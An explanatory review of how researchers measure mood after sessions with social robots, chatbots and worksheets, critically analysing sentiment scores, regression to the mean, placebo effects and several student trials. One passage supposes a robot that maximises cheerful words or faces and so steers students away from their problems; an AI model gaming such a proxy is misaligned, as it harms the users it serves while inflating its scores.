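Most accuracy figures for sentiment programs measure how well the programs match readers' judgments of a text. By this measure, VADER's accuracy in classifying tweets was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, better than the 0.84 of individual human raters. *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* notes that researchers had checked whether VADER could tell if a short text was positive, but not whether it could measure the writer's emotions.

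Fewer studies compare sentiment scores with people's own reports. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) compared VADER scores for one person's diaries over about six months with that person's regular self-ratings. Of all the ratings, happiness had the strongest positive correlation with the diary's sentiment and stress had the strongest negative one. These correlations are in the expected directions and suggest that sentiment scores can track the mood of someone who writes often, but they come from a single person who had chosen to keep a diary.

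*GenAI-DBT* (2026) reports a randomised pilot that compared a general chatbot with a platform for mindfulness training based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which is related to CBT. Participants' writing became more positive on the mindfulness platform than with the general chatbot, but the groups did not differ significantly in the moods they reported by choosing an emoji. Emoji ratings are coarse, and a pilot can easily miss a real difference. People who practise mindfulness may also pick up its vocabulary of calm and acceptance before they feel any calmer. The paper concludes that sentiment analysis can complement people's own reports but should not replace them.

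Random errors in scoring individual texts largely cancel out when researchers average over huge numbers of them. The 2020 review describes an analysis of more than 800 million Twitter posts that found daily rhythms in anger, sadness and fatigue. A robot session yields only six or seven answers from one student, so misreading a single "not at all calm" can shift the result.

### Faces, voices and bodies

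The Cambridge researchers scored faces by running their video through a program called FaceChannel. It estimates valence and arousal (how intense an expression is), each from -1 to +1. Developers train such programs on images that people have labelled, so at best the scores match what an observer would think of the face.

Observers are often wrong about what someone feels. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that people express the same emotion in different ways, depending on culture, situation and individual habit. The same expression can also accompany different emotions. People scowl when they are angry or concentrating, and smile when they are pleased or embarrassed. A student struggling to describe a painful experience may frown from the effort, and talking changes the shape of the mouth.

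The Cambridge data also need to be read with caution. Facial valence averaged -0.01 on a scale from -1 to +1, with a standard deviation of 0.83, so many of the readings must have been close to one end or the other. Most people's faces are fairly neutral for much of a quiet conversation, so the program may have been exaggerating small movements. The margins of error are also too small, much as they were for loneliness and stress, because many of the 8,436 readings were repeat readings of the same student, taken only moments apart.

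A simpler measure is how long a student talks, which a computer can time accurately from a voice recording. Longer answers may show that the student is opening up, but they may also show that the question was complicated or that the student was rambling. Some people talk more than others, so researchers should compare each student with their own earlier sessions, as the Cambridge team did. Pitch, loudness and pauses could add information about tension, but the team analysed only duration.

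Length also affects other measures. Laban and colleagues treated a growing number of adjectives as a sign of richer emotional language, but their software counted every adjective, including ones like "wooden" as well as ones like "sad". They also reported the number of adjectives per answer without adjusting for its length. By their estimates, answers grew by about 40% between the first session and the fifth, while adjectives grew by a little under 50%. Most of the increase in adjectives is therefore what one would expect from students talking for longer.

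Sensors on the body measure physical signs of emotion instead of words. Researchers measure skin conductance by passing a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. Stress or excitement makes people sweat, which makes the skin conduct better. The signal shows how activated a person is but not whether the feeling is pleasant, so a student laughing at the robot may produce much the same reading as one who is afraid of it. Room temperature and movement also affect the signal.

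An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers often take stronger alpha waves (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second) as a sign of relaxation, although closing the eyes also produces them. Electrical signals from blinking and jaw movements can obscure those from the brain. EEG therefore suits a student sitting still for a breathing exercise, as in a trial of robot-led breathing that used it, better than one who talks and gestures for 17 minutes. Wearing electrodes may also make a student more nervous.

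### Why darker talk can go with a better mood

A sentiment score reflects what a student is talking about, which may differ from how she feels while talking. The word "anxious" gets the same score whether she is anxious now or describing an interview last spring. Reappraisal makes this mismatch almost unavoidable, because she has to bring up a bad experience before she can see it differently. Her answer may contain ten sentences about a failure and one about what she learned from it. The average score for her words would be negative even if that one sentence helped her.

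Naming a feeling may itself bring relief, an effect psychologists call affect labelling. Laban and colleagues use it to explain why students felt better after talking about bad experiences. A student who tells the robot that everything is great may therefore score well on sentiment but get nothing out of the session. Negative language doesn't prove progress either, since someone who keeps repeating the same grievance also uses a lot of it.

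This makes sentiment a poor target for a robot. The happy facial expressions that the full version of VITA rewards are a poor target too. A robot that maximised cheerful words or faces could learn to steer students away from their problems, which would raise its scores while making its conversations less useful.

### What to measure around a short session

For a session of 15 or 20 minutes, the main outcome should be a self-report scale of how people feel at that moment, given just before and just after the session. The IMS-12 is a sensible choice for a conversation about troubles in general, ideally with an extra question about tiredness. For a session that only aims to calm people, a six-item anxiety scale would be enough. Researchers should choose the main scale in advance.

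A one-word answer is easy to add, but students should give it before they see the scale. In the Cambridge study, eight of the 14 most common words were also on the IMS-12, including "apathetic", "calm", "proud" and "hopeful". If students filled in the scale first, as the order of the description suggests, some may have borrowed a word they had just read, which would partly explain why the two measures agree. Human raters could score the answers from a study of this size in minutes, and this would avoid treating "hopeful" as neutral.

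Transcripts and speech duration help researchers understand what happened in a session, such as which question made students open up. Researchers should score each part of the conversation separately, so that the student's description of the problem does not mask the sentiment of what they say after the reappraisal. Facial analysis adds too little to justify filming students in distress, and the law restricts it in some places.

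Students should complete the GAD-7 and PHQ-9 at the start of the programme and again at least two weeks after it ends. Between sessions, they could fill in the IMS-12 on their phones. *Ecological Momentary Mood, Resilience, and Mental Health Status* used it twice a day for two weeks with soldiers in training, whose commanders had to hand them their phones each morning and evening. Students would not need this arrangement because they already have their phones. A rating in the evening after a session would show whether any improvement in mood had lasted until bedtime.

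## What a change after a session can show

A student's mood score may rise between the start and end of a session because the conversation helped, or because she arrived on an unusually bad morning, expected to feel better, or wanted to please the researcher. Only the study's design can rule out these other explanations, because a statistical model just measures the change.

### The terms of a mixed-effects model

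Laban and colleagues analysed 188 mood scores, one from before and one from after each of 94 sessions. These are not 188 independent pieces of evidence, because a cheerful student tends to score high every time. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each student a personal starting level. In its simple form, the model is:

score = baseline + after-session effect + session number + personal intercept + error

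The after-session effect applies only to scores from the end of a session. The session number is multiplied by the estimated change per session.

| Term | Estimate for mood in the Cambridge study | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.78 | The average student's mood before a session, leaving out any trend |
| After-session effect | +0.59 | How much higher mood is after a session than before it |
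| Session number | +0.02 per session | Whether mood rises or falls over the programme |
| Personal intercept | Standard deviation of about 0.62 | How far each student's usual mood is from the average |
| Error | Standard deviation of about 0.68 | Everything else, such as a bad night or a careless answer |

For a student whose usual mood is half a point below average, the model predicts a score of 4.78 + (3 × 0.02) − 0.5 = 4.34 before her third session and 4.93 afterwards. If she scores 5.2 after the session, the remaining 0.27 counts as error, even if a friend's kind text message caused it.

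This version assumes the same lift for every student in every session. Researchers could test whether the lift shrinks as the robot becomes familiar by adding a term that multiplies the after-session effect by the session number. They could also let the effect vary between students to test whether some respond more than others.

Researchers can also separate a student's usual level of anxiety from how anxious the student is on a given day. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a 15-day trial that compared a robot called Blossom with a chatbot and worksheets. For each session, its model includes the student's average anxiety relative to other students and that day's anxiety relative to the student's own average.

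### Relief and lasting improvement

A student could leave every session happier and still be no better off at the end of term. If her mood rises from 4 to 5 in each of five sessions, she gets relief each time, but it wears off before the next one. If her scores before the sessions were instead 4, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8, some improvement would be lasting between sessions, because each of those scores comes after days without the robot.

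In the Cambridge study, the estimated change per session was close to zero, with a margin of error from −0.05 to +0.09 points. That range allows anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.36 between the first and fifth sessions. The study therefore found no accumulation across sessions, but it could easily have missed a modest amount.

Slow trends are generally harder to detect than immediate relief. Kian and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 39% chance of detecting a day-to-day change in anxiety as large as the one they estimated. For an 80% chance, the change would have had to be nearly twice as large.

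### How large is 0.59 points?

Before sessions, the Cambridge students' mood scores had a standard deviation of 0.93. Dividing 0.59 by 0.93 gives an effect size of about 0.63. (The raw averages before and after a session also differ by 0.63, but that figure is in points and the match is a coincidence.)

An effect of 0.63 is conventionally called medium, but that convention is mostly used for differences between a treated group and a comparison group. This figure measures change in the same students from before to after the session, so it includes everything that changed during that time, whatever the cause. It does not show how long the improvement lasted, how many students felt it, or whether any felt worse.

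*Metacognitive therapy and work-focus for patients with depression* reports a trial with people on sick leave. Depression in the treated group improved by 1.54 standard deviations from start to finish, while the waiting group improved by 0.36. The controlled effect was 1.13. The therapy clearly worked, but the before-and-after figure overstated its effect by more than a third.

The effect size also depends on the divisor. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the changes rather than of the scores, as Kian and colleagues did for single sessions. If students' scores before and after a Cambridge session correlated at 0.8, dividing this way would give the same 0.59 points an effect size of about 1.0. Effect sizes from two studies are directly comparable only if they were calculated with the same kind of divisor.

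### Why low scores tend to rise anyway

An unusually low or high score tends to be followed by one closer to the average, a pattern called regression to the mean. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* (Troy, 2020) gives the example of about 20,000 patients who score 60 on a quality-of-life scale with an average of 50. Only about half of them have a true quality of life of 60. Nearly all the rest have a true quality of life of 50 and happened to score ten points too high. When researchers measure the whole group again, its average is about 55, although no patient's quality of life has changed.

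If the overall average and spread stay the same, the expected change is:

expected change = (1 − r) × (group mean − starting score)

Here r is the correlation between the first and second scores without treatment. For a student who starts one point below average, the formula predicts a rise of 0.2 points if r is 0.8, and 0.5 points if r is 0.5. The score of a student who starts one point above average should fall by the same amount.

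These rises and falls cancel out when averaged over everyone, so regression to the mean probably explains little of the 0.59. The Cambridge students booked each session at the end of the previous one, so they couldn't easily save their visits for bad days. The first session may be an exception, since some students may have answered the poster during a low week.

The problem is much larger when a study admits only students with low mood. If researchers admit only students whose mood is at least one standard deviation below average, Troy's formula for this case gives an average rise in mood of about 0.5 points with no treatment. This calculation uses the Cambridge spread of 0.93 and the stability of 0.65 that Nahum and colleagues found for the scale.

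Students can also select themselves by using a tool when they feel bad. During the optional second week of the Blossom trial, one student went to the robot on days when they felt "crappy". If students can open an app whenever they like, its records will contain many such moments. A real low mood takes time to lift, so r is probably higher over 15 minutes than over two weeks. But any part of a low score that came from careless answering can disappear at the next questionnaire.

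Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, measured how much people improve before treatment begins. They followed 8,744 patients at a Swedish online clinic from the day they asked for help to the day they started therapy, a median of 51 days later. Insomnia fell by 0.58 standard deviations, depression by 0.38 and panic symptoms by 0.36. One of the two social anxiety scales showed no improvement.

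Waiting time accounted for only about 19% of the fall in depression and 8% of the fall in insomnia before treatment. Huhn and colleagues could not identify the cause of the rest. Patients may have emphasized their symptoms when asking for help, or felt relieved after an assessment. A university that compares sign-up forms with scores at the end of a programme could therefore credit the programme with improvement that happened before it began. The researchers recommend reporting scores from both screening and the start of treatment.

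People may also report unusually high distress on the first questionnaire simply because it is the first. The review *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* cites a strong effect of this kind among several thousand college students, but *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* found no systematic drift over a week of repeated reports. A practice round before the study begins is an easy precaution.

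*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) shows that a popular method of subtracting the expected regression can produce both false positives and false negatives. The paper examines claims that a treatment's effect depends on where people start, such as "the saddest students gained most". Low starters tend to gain more even if the treatment does nothing, so such a claim needs a comparison group in which the saddest students gained less.

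### Expectation, politeness and novelty

Students who volunteer to meet a well-being robot have good reason to expect it to improve their well-being. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people fare with an inactive digital tool. It combines 30 trials in which the comparison group used a digital placebo, a program that resembles the treatment but lacks some or all of its active part. One kind replaces therapy exercises with general health information.

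PHQ-9 scores in the placebo groups improved by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. The improvement was 0.30 among non-patients and 0.69 among people with a psychiatric diagnosis. Expectation probably explains some of this, but Hosono and colleagues had no untreated groups to separate it from natural recovery. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies* cites an analysis in which untreated depression eased by 10–15% within 2 to 20 weeks.

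A student programme with no control group that lowers PHQ-9 scores by 0.3 standard deviations has therefore done about as well as a typical placebo. The Cambridge figure of 0.63 isn't directly comparable, because it measures mood minutes after a conversation rather than symptoms over weeks.

The AI label may raise expectations by itself. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping. Those who believed this expected to do better, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and faster with a fake AI even after researchers told them to expect poor performance. Performing a task is very different from feeling less lonely, but the second result suggests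 that describing a robot modestly might not remove the placebo effect.

A placebo effect makes a student feel better, whereas a demand effect only leads her to give the answer she thinks the researcher wants. The Cambridge students completed the same 12 mood items twice, about 17 minutes apart, the second time just after a robot had thanked them and wished them well. They could easily have guessed that the researchers hoped for an improvement. Researchers can reduce demand effects by keeping answers anonymous and telling students that bad sessions are just as interesting as good ones. A comparison group also helps if its members want to please the researchers just as much.

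Novelty can distort results in either direction. Students in the Blossom trial's robot group recalled being nervous on the first day, partly because they worried about using the robot incorrectly. Anxiety caused by that worry may fall after a session simply because nothing went wrong. Excitement about a new robot could also lift mood for a few sessions and then fade, hiding a real benefit that was slowly growing. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that 15 days was too short to distinguish lasting benefits from novelty.

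### Exams, payment and missing students

The Blossom trial took place in the last two weeks of the semester and overlapped with some students' final exams. Exam timing has little effect on a change measured within 15 minutes but can strongly affect one measured over weeks. A programme can look effective because exams ended, while one that finishes in exam week may look useless even if it kept students from feeling much worse. A comparison group solves this problem only if both groups take part over the same dates.

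Kian and colleagues paid each student $150 for finishing the study, even if they skipped every optional session. Only 4 of 42 students left, and the payment may have helped to keep the rest. A campus service would not pay its users, and many might stop using it. *Smartphone apps for mental health* describes two app trials, one of which kept 59% of participants to the end of treatment and 49% to a later follow-up, while the other kept 26% and 18%.

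Dropout can make a programme look more effective than it is. Suppose half the students improve by 4 points and half get worse by 2, so the true average improvement is 1 point. If everyone who got worse leaves before the last questionnaire, the average improvement among those who remain is 4 points. A mixed-effects model can use the scores that students gave before leaving, but this solves the problem only if those scores explain why they left. If a student quit because the last session upset them, the data may not show it.

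Like Shah and colleagues, the Blossom researchers excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9, so their results may not apply to the most depressed students. Among the remaining students, those with mild symptoms have little room to improve. Some students will also have scored below 15 only by luck, and regression to the mean will tend to raise their next scores, making the programme look slightly worse.

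### Many tests on few students

If researchers test 18 unrelated outcomes and nothing has really changed, they have about a 60% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold of 0.05. The exact figure doesn't apply to the Cambridge outcomes because they are related to one another, but testing so many still raises the risk of a false positive.

Kian and colleagues tested anxiety on eight days in each group and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method ranks the eight p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with one-eighth of 0.05, the next with two-eighths of 0.05, and so on. Every result up to the largest p-value that passes counts as significant. The correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and misses fewer real effects than stricter corrections.

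Statistical corrections cannot make up for a small sample. With 14 students, the average change within the group must be at least 0.58 times the standard deviation of the individual changes to reach significance. A smaller true effect reaches significance only when chance exaggerates it, so significant results from small studies tend to overestimate the effect. Researchers also cannot conclude that two groups differ just because one changed significantly and the other did not. They have to test the difference between the groups directly.

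### What a convincing trial needs

Above all, researchers should randomly assign students to the programme or to a comparison activity that takes the same time and seems just as worthwhile. For the Cambridge programme, students in the comparison group could sit in the same room and talk with the same robot about neutral subjects. To test whether reappraisal matters, researchers could have the robot ask about the same good and bad experiences without offering a new interpretation. They should also ask both groups beforehand how much they expect to benefit.

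A waitlist is a weaker comparison, and people on one can still get some help. In *Two in one*, a trial of an online programme for chronic pain and depression, the waitlist group improved noticeably. The researchers suggest that some people may have benefited from tracking their symptoms and talking to study staff, while others may have found help elsewhere.

The difference between groups is usually smaller when the comparison is an active control. *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* combined two studies in which mindfulness apps beat active controls by 0.27 standard deviations, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A trial would need about 215 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

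Before recruiting anyone, researchers should publicly register one main outcome, when they will measure it and how they will analyse it. They can still report other outcomes as exploratory. They should take at least one measurement weeks or months after the last session, while the comparison group is still intact, because a student's mood right after a session is weak evidence of how she will cope next term.

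They should also decide in advance how much change counts. The reliable change threshold is the smallest change in one person's score that measurement error would rarely produce:

threshold = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

The Cambridge mood scale has a standard deviation of 0.93 and a reliability of 0.92, which puts the threshold at about 0.73 points. The average rise of 0.59 is below it. Measurement error is very unlikely to explain the average rise over 94 sessions, but it could explain a typical student's rise after one session.

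A real change can be too small for the person to notice. *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* compared changes in depression scores with patients' own judgments. Patients who said they felt "the same" had improved by an average of 4.4 to 6.4 points on this 63-point questionnaire. Researchers often treat a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, but a student who starts with a score of 4 cannot improve by that much.

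Finally, a trial should report how many students got worse in each group. If 80 students gain one point and 20 lose two, the average still rises by 0.4. In *Effectiveness of a Transdiagnostic Guided Internet-Delivered Protocol for Emotional Disorders*, 4% of patients in the online programme had worse depression at follow-up, compared with 13% in usual care. The overall pattern of outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. Without the usual-care figure, readers might have blamed the programme for every patient in the online group who got worse.

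Counts of participants who got worse need to include those who dropped out. *Effectiveness of a Novel Integrative Online Treatment for Depression (Deprexis)* reports that 4.3% of treated participants deteriorated, against 7.7% of controls, but the analysis left out dropouts, who may have included some of those who fared worst. Small studies reveal little about harm even when nobody drops out. If none of 21 students gets worse, the true rate of worsening could still be as high as 13%.

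## Robot, chatbot or worksheet: does a physical body help?

The Cambridge study could not show whether the robot's body made a difference, because every student talked to a robot. Testing that would require offering the same exercise with and without a physical robot. A benefit is plausible. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (Konijn, Peeper and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 38 studies in which people responded more positively and more socially to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen. A robot on a desk is also harder to forget than a browser tab. But students can enjoy a robot's company without becoming less anxious, so a fair test has to measure both enjoyment and anxiety.

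### Two exercises, delivered in three ways

The Blossom trial at the University of Southern California (USC) is the most direct comparison among students. Kian and colleagues compared 14 students who used the robot where they lived, 12 who used a text chatbot and 12 who filled in online worksheets. The students had to complete an exercise every day for eight days and could continue for another seven. Kian and colleagues describe the students as "split" into groups but don't mention random assignment, and the groups differed noticeably at the start.

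Each day, students chose one of two CBT exercises. In "cognitive restructuring", they picked out a distorted thought and looked for evidence against it. In "coping strategies", they defined a problem and its triggers, then worked out how to handle it. The worksheet group answered fixed questions on a single web page. For the other two groups, GPT-3.5 ran the exercise as a conversation, following a prompt of two or three sentences that described the exercise and told the model it was a therapist. The researchers had tried adding sample conversations to the prompt, but GPT-3.5 kept repeating the samples' wording.

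Blossom is a small tabletop robot with a grey crocheted cover. Each one cost about $450 to build, including its computer. It spoke the model's replies in a female voice while tilting its head from side to side. Between replies, its head rose and fell as if it were breathing slowly, which the researchers hoped would encourage students to breathe slowly too. Students in all three groups typed their answers, which kept the conditions similar and gave students some privacy. Typing was also necessary because all seven speech recognition programs the researchers tested struggled with the range of accents on campus.

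GPT-3.5 also checked each reply before it reached a student. The researchers used a separate prompt to ask it, "Given the above context, is the following advice given by the therapist problematic?" and allowed only a yes or a no. They chose this wording by writing more than 200 examples of inappropriate replies and testing how well different prompts caught them. The paper doesn't report how accurate the final version was or how many replies it blocked.

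The moderator checked only the advice, not whether the student's own message was a sign of danger. To address that risk, the researchers consulted the university's ethics board and then excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9. They also showed a helpline number after every session.

### A different winner on each measure

Students filled in a 29-item anxiety questionnaire before and after each session. On days 1, 8 and 15 they also completed the Outcome Questionnaire-45, which measures general psychological distress from 0 to 180. Distress improved most in the worksheet group, the robot group had the most days with a clear drop in anxiety, and chatbot users came back voluntarily most often.

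| Measure | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distress on day 1 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Change in distress by day 15 | About −9 (d = 0.60) | About −2, not significant | About −18 (d = 1.22) |
| Required days with a significant fall in anxiety | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Anxiety after a session, compared with worksheets | −6.26 | −6.74 | (Reference group) |
| Optional days used, out of 7 | 2.07 | 3.67 | 1.08 |
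| Median length of an exercise | 6.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

The effect sizes for distress are based on the spread of the changes in scores. If they are based on the spread of the starting scores instead, they are smaller, at about 0.94 for worksheets and 0.56 for the robot, but the order is the same.

Kian and colleagues tested whether distress fell within each group, but not whether it fell more in one group than in another. A rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that chance could explain the gaps between worksheets and the robot (p ≈ 0.12) and between the robot and the chatbot (p ≈ 0.3). By the same calculation, worksheets did better than the chatbot (p ≈ 0.03), but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for three comparisons.

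The chatbot group also started with less distress, so it had less room to improve. The researchers think starting differences are unlikely to explain the results because those differences weren't statistically significant. But with a dozen students in a group, a 14-point gap can matter a great deal without reaching significance. After two weeks with the robot, students had an average distress score of 58.6, which was still worse than the chatbot group's score on the first day. Regression to the mean would also have favoured the two groups that started higher.

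The worksheets are also unlikely to account for the whole 18-point fall. At five or six minutes each, the eight required exercises took less than an hour in total, and the worksheet group practised least in the optional week. One plausible advantage of the worksheets is that they showed students every step of the exercise. Two clinicians read about a tenth of the robot and chatbot transcripts and found that GPT-3.5 started close to the exercise but moved away from it when that seemed useful, for example to explain a concept or discuss what was holding the student back. They thought this resembled good therapy, but it may have left students with less practice in the skill itself.

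The robot group's anxiety fell significantly on five days, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The group had more members and higher anxiety than the chatbot group, and both make a significant fall more likely on any given day. On the first day, anxiety averaged 66.4 in the robot group and 46.8 in the chatbot group, on a scale that starts at 29. By day 7, the median chatbot user scored 32 before the session and 30 after it, which left little room for further improvement.

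Kian and colleagues note that the robot may also have made its users nervous, giving their anxiety further to fall. Their daily figures contain an inconsistency. On the chatbot's first day, the printed averages fall by 2.1 points, which is outside the margin of error given for that fall (2.6 to 9.3).

The mixed-effects model accounts for the starting differences better because it adjusts for students' anxiety before each session. Robot users finished 6.26 points lower than worksheet users, and chatbot users 6.74 points lower. The half-point difference between robot and chatbot is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The conversation therefore seems to have helped in the short term, but there is no sign in the model's results that the robot's body added to the benefit.

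More anxious students benefited more from a conversation. For a student whose anxiety before sessions was usually 10 points above average, the model predicts a score about 10.7 points lower after a robot session than after a worksheet. For a student 10 points below average, the robot's predicted advantage is only 1.9 points. The model predicts lower scores after a worksheet only for students at least 14 points below average.

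Chatbot users averaged about a day and a half more voluntary use than robot users, but neither this difference nor the others in voluntary use were statistically significant. Yet in interviews, robot users were the most positive about daily sessions, and some said that seeing Blossom on the desk reminded them to practise.

### What students complained about

There were many complaints about GPT-3.5, from both robot and chatbot users. Students called its advice generic, and one robot user said it always told them to calm down. It sometimes tried to end the conversation while the student still wanted to talk. It kept no record of earlier sessions but would say things like "Let's talk about this next time", so some students believed it remembered them. The moderator had no reason to block such a sentence, because it isn't bad advice.

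Some students left a session feeling worse. One chatbot user said they left more upset after thinking about problems that hadn't been on their mind. Another felt that the chatbot was only trying to draw out negative emotions. Two chatbot users were disheartened because it didn't seem to care what they said. Some robot users also reported a lower mood after going over their worries, and a worksheet user felt stressed afterwards because the problem was still there. The researchers don't say how many students had such experiences, so we can't tell from the interviews which version upset people most often.

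Robot users were much less critical of the same language model than chatbot users were. Several compared Blossom to a friend or a pet, whereas a chatbot user said, "There is nobody there. It's just a bot." One robot user reported fewer panic attacks, and another took Blossom's advice to talk to people who cared about them and went to see their best friend. One student in this trial thought a robot that cute had less authority than a licensed therapist, although Shah and colleagues had raised the possibility that people defer to robots.

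These differences could come from the voice as much as from the body, because Blossom spoke while the chatbot only displayed text. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects and suggest adding a chatbot with a voice to future trials.

### Students told the robot more

The same transcripts provide the best evidence for the robot. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had four trained undergraduates classify what the 26 robot and chatbot users wrote. For each message, they judged how much factual information the student disclosed, how much the student disclosed opinions and feelings, and whether the student was actively engaged. "My chemistry final is on Friday" would be a fact, while "I feel like a fraud in that class" would be a feeling.

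The share of messages expressing highly intimate opinions or feelings rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot, but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. Active engagement rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. The robot and chatbot trends differed statistically significantly on both measures (p = 0.01 and p = 0.03), but not on the disclosure of facts.

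The classifiers agreed reasonably well, and the result fits what students said in the interviews about feeling connected to Blossom. But the analysis compares only two of the fifteen days. Chatbot users also started less distressed, so they may have had less to confide or run out of things to say sooner. And if opening up had relieved distress over the two weeks, the robot group should have improved more than the worksheet group, whose members had nobody to open up to.

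### Breathing with a robot or a laptop

A breathing exercise needs very little conversation, so it is a simpler test of the robot's presence. In *Robots as Mental Health Coaches*, Klęczek, Rice and Alimardani (2024) randomly assigned 44 students to do a breathing exercise with either a Pepper robot or a laptop. Eight recordings were too noisy or incomplete to use, leaving 18 students in each group.

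The researchers stressed the students with mental arithmetic under time pressure. For the next four minutes, the students breathed in for five seconds and out for seven, with one-second pauses in between. Both groups followed a circle that grew and shrank on a screen. Pepper also explained the exercise aloud, raised and lowered its arms in time with the breathing and offered encouragement. The laptop group read similar instructions and encouragement.

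The students rated their stress before and after the exercise. Sensors on their fingers measured skin conductance, and an EEG measured the difference in alpha waves between the left and right sides of the forehead, which some researchers use to estimate whether an emotion is positive or negative. None of the three measures differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.11 for reported stress, 0.71 for skin conductance and 0.096 for the EEG). Students also gave the robot and the laptop similar ratings for enjoyment, trust and five other qualities.

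Klęczek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the groups' emotional responses differed. When they plotted skin conductance against the EEG measure, the laptop group seemed to lean towards boredom and the robot group towards either calm or excitement. A machine-learning program using both measures identified the correct group for 62% of students, or about 22 out of 36. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. The researchers also chose this test after noticing the pattern, which makes a chance finding more likely.

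The paper also defines its EEG measure inconsistently. The text gives the calculation as right minus left, but the printed formula is left minus right, and the order determines whether a student counts as having felt good or bad. The safest conclusion is that four minutes of slow breathing worked about equally well with either device, although a trial this small could have missed a moderate difference.

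### Better attendance, no better mood

Students who try online CBT without a therapist often give up, so a robot could be useful just by helping them continue. Konijn and colleagues tested this in two studies in the Netherlands with NAO, a small humanoid robot. In both studies, the robot followed a script and did not use a language model.

In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 39 students who felt lonely during the COVID-19 pandemic to a text website, the same website with an on-screen character, or a robot. Over three sessions within a week, students learned to ask whether a distressing thought was a fact or an opinion and practised slow breathing. On a scale from 1 to 6, robot users rated how much they had practised the breathing between sessions at 5.1, compared with 3.1 for the on-screen character and 1.8 for text alone. They also felt more involved with the robot than the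 other groups did with their websites. But loneliness did not differ between the groups afterwards.

The robot users had to travel to use NAO, while the others took part wherever they liked. People who travel to a session may take the exercises more seriously, whether or not a robot is there. The researchers point this out, and in the second study everyone came to the laboratory.

That study used three half-hour sessions from MoodPep, an online programme that Dutch universities offer their students. Twelve students did the sessions with a talking, moving NAO robot, and ten used a laptop that showed a picture of the same robot. The researchers had calculated in advance that they needed 42 participants. Students who used the robot reported a stronger alliance, which is a working relationship like the one between a client and a therapist. The paper also reports that they were more satisfied,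 but it gives the same p-values for satisfaction as for alliance, which may be a copying error.

The difference in between-session practice disappeared once both groups had to travel (p = 0.47). Robot users did attend every session, while two of the ten laptop users dropped out after the first, lowering that group's attendance to 87%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.043 for this difference, but the calculation seems to treat all 66 planned sessions as independent. Comparing students instead of sessions, with two dropouts out of ten against none out of twelve, gives a p-value of about 0.2.

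PHQ-9 scores didn't improve more with the robot either. A difference was unlikely to show because the students had few symptoms to begin with, and the sessions were only three to six days apart while the questionnaire covers two weeks. Konijn and colleagues call the robot "more effective" than the screen for adherence, alliance and satisfaction. The evidence for alliance is fairly good, but the evidence for adherence comes mostly from the study in which only one group had to leave home.

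In the USC, Pepper and MoodPep comparisons, the robot spoke while the screen relied on text, so none of them can isolate the effect of a body. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) describes a better design for this purpose. Each student tries a Pepper robot, an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker and a laptop within about an hour. Because the speaker has a voice but no humanlike body, comparing it with Pepper comes closer to showing what the body contributes. The tasks are getting information about lecture recordings and using the device as a sounding board, however, so the study concerns practical support more than therapy. (Purrble, a plush robot that doesn't talk, offers a body without the conversation.)

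### More students, but no comparison

The USC group has since built a more capable version of its system, described in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026). It connects Blossom to a website that shows the exercises and to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Fifteen students and fifteen therapists advised on the design. At their suggestion, the researchers made the robot's movements less distracting, added a choice of voices and made Blossom lean towards a hand that strokes it.

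The researchers then tested the system with 103 people who scored at least 5 on the GAD-7, after excluding anyone at moderate or high risk of suicide. In one 90-minute laboratory visit, each participant had a conversation about worry or unhelpful thoughts and then did two physical exercises, such as muscle relaxation or paced breathing. Among the 100 people with complete data, the changes were very large for one visit: stress fell by 1.40 standard deviations, anxiety by 1.25 and negative emotion by 1.49, while positive emotion rose by 0.54.

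No participants did the same exercises without the robot, or just sat in the room for the same time. The researchers therefore do not attribute any of the improvement to the robot's body, and say it could also reflect repeated questionnaires, the passage of time or growing comfort with the setting. The anxiety result has a further weakness because participants answered six anxiety questions at the start but only three afterwards. If the first score included the dropped questions, which were about feeling tense, relaxed and worried, the change in questions could explain some of the apparent fall in anxiety.

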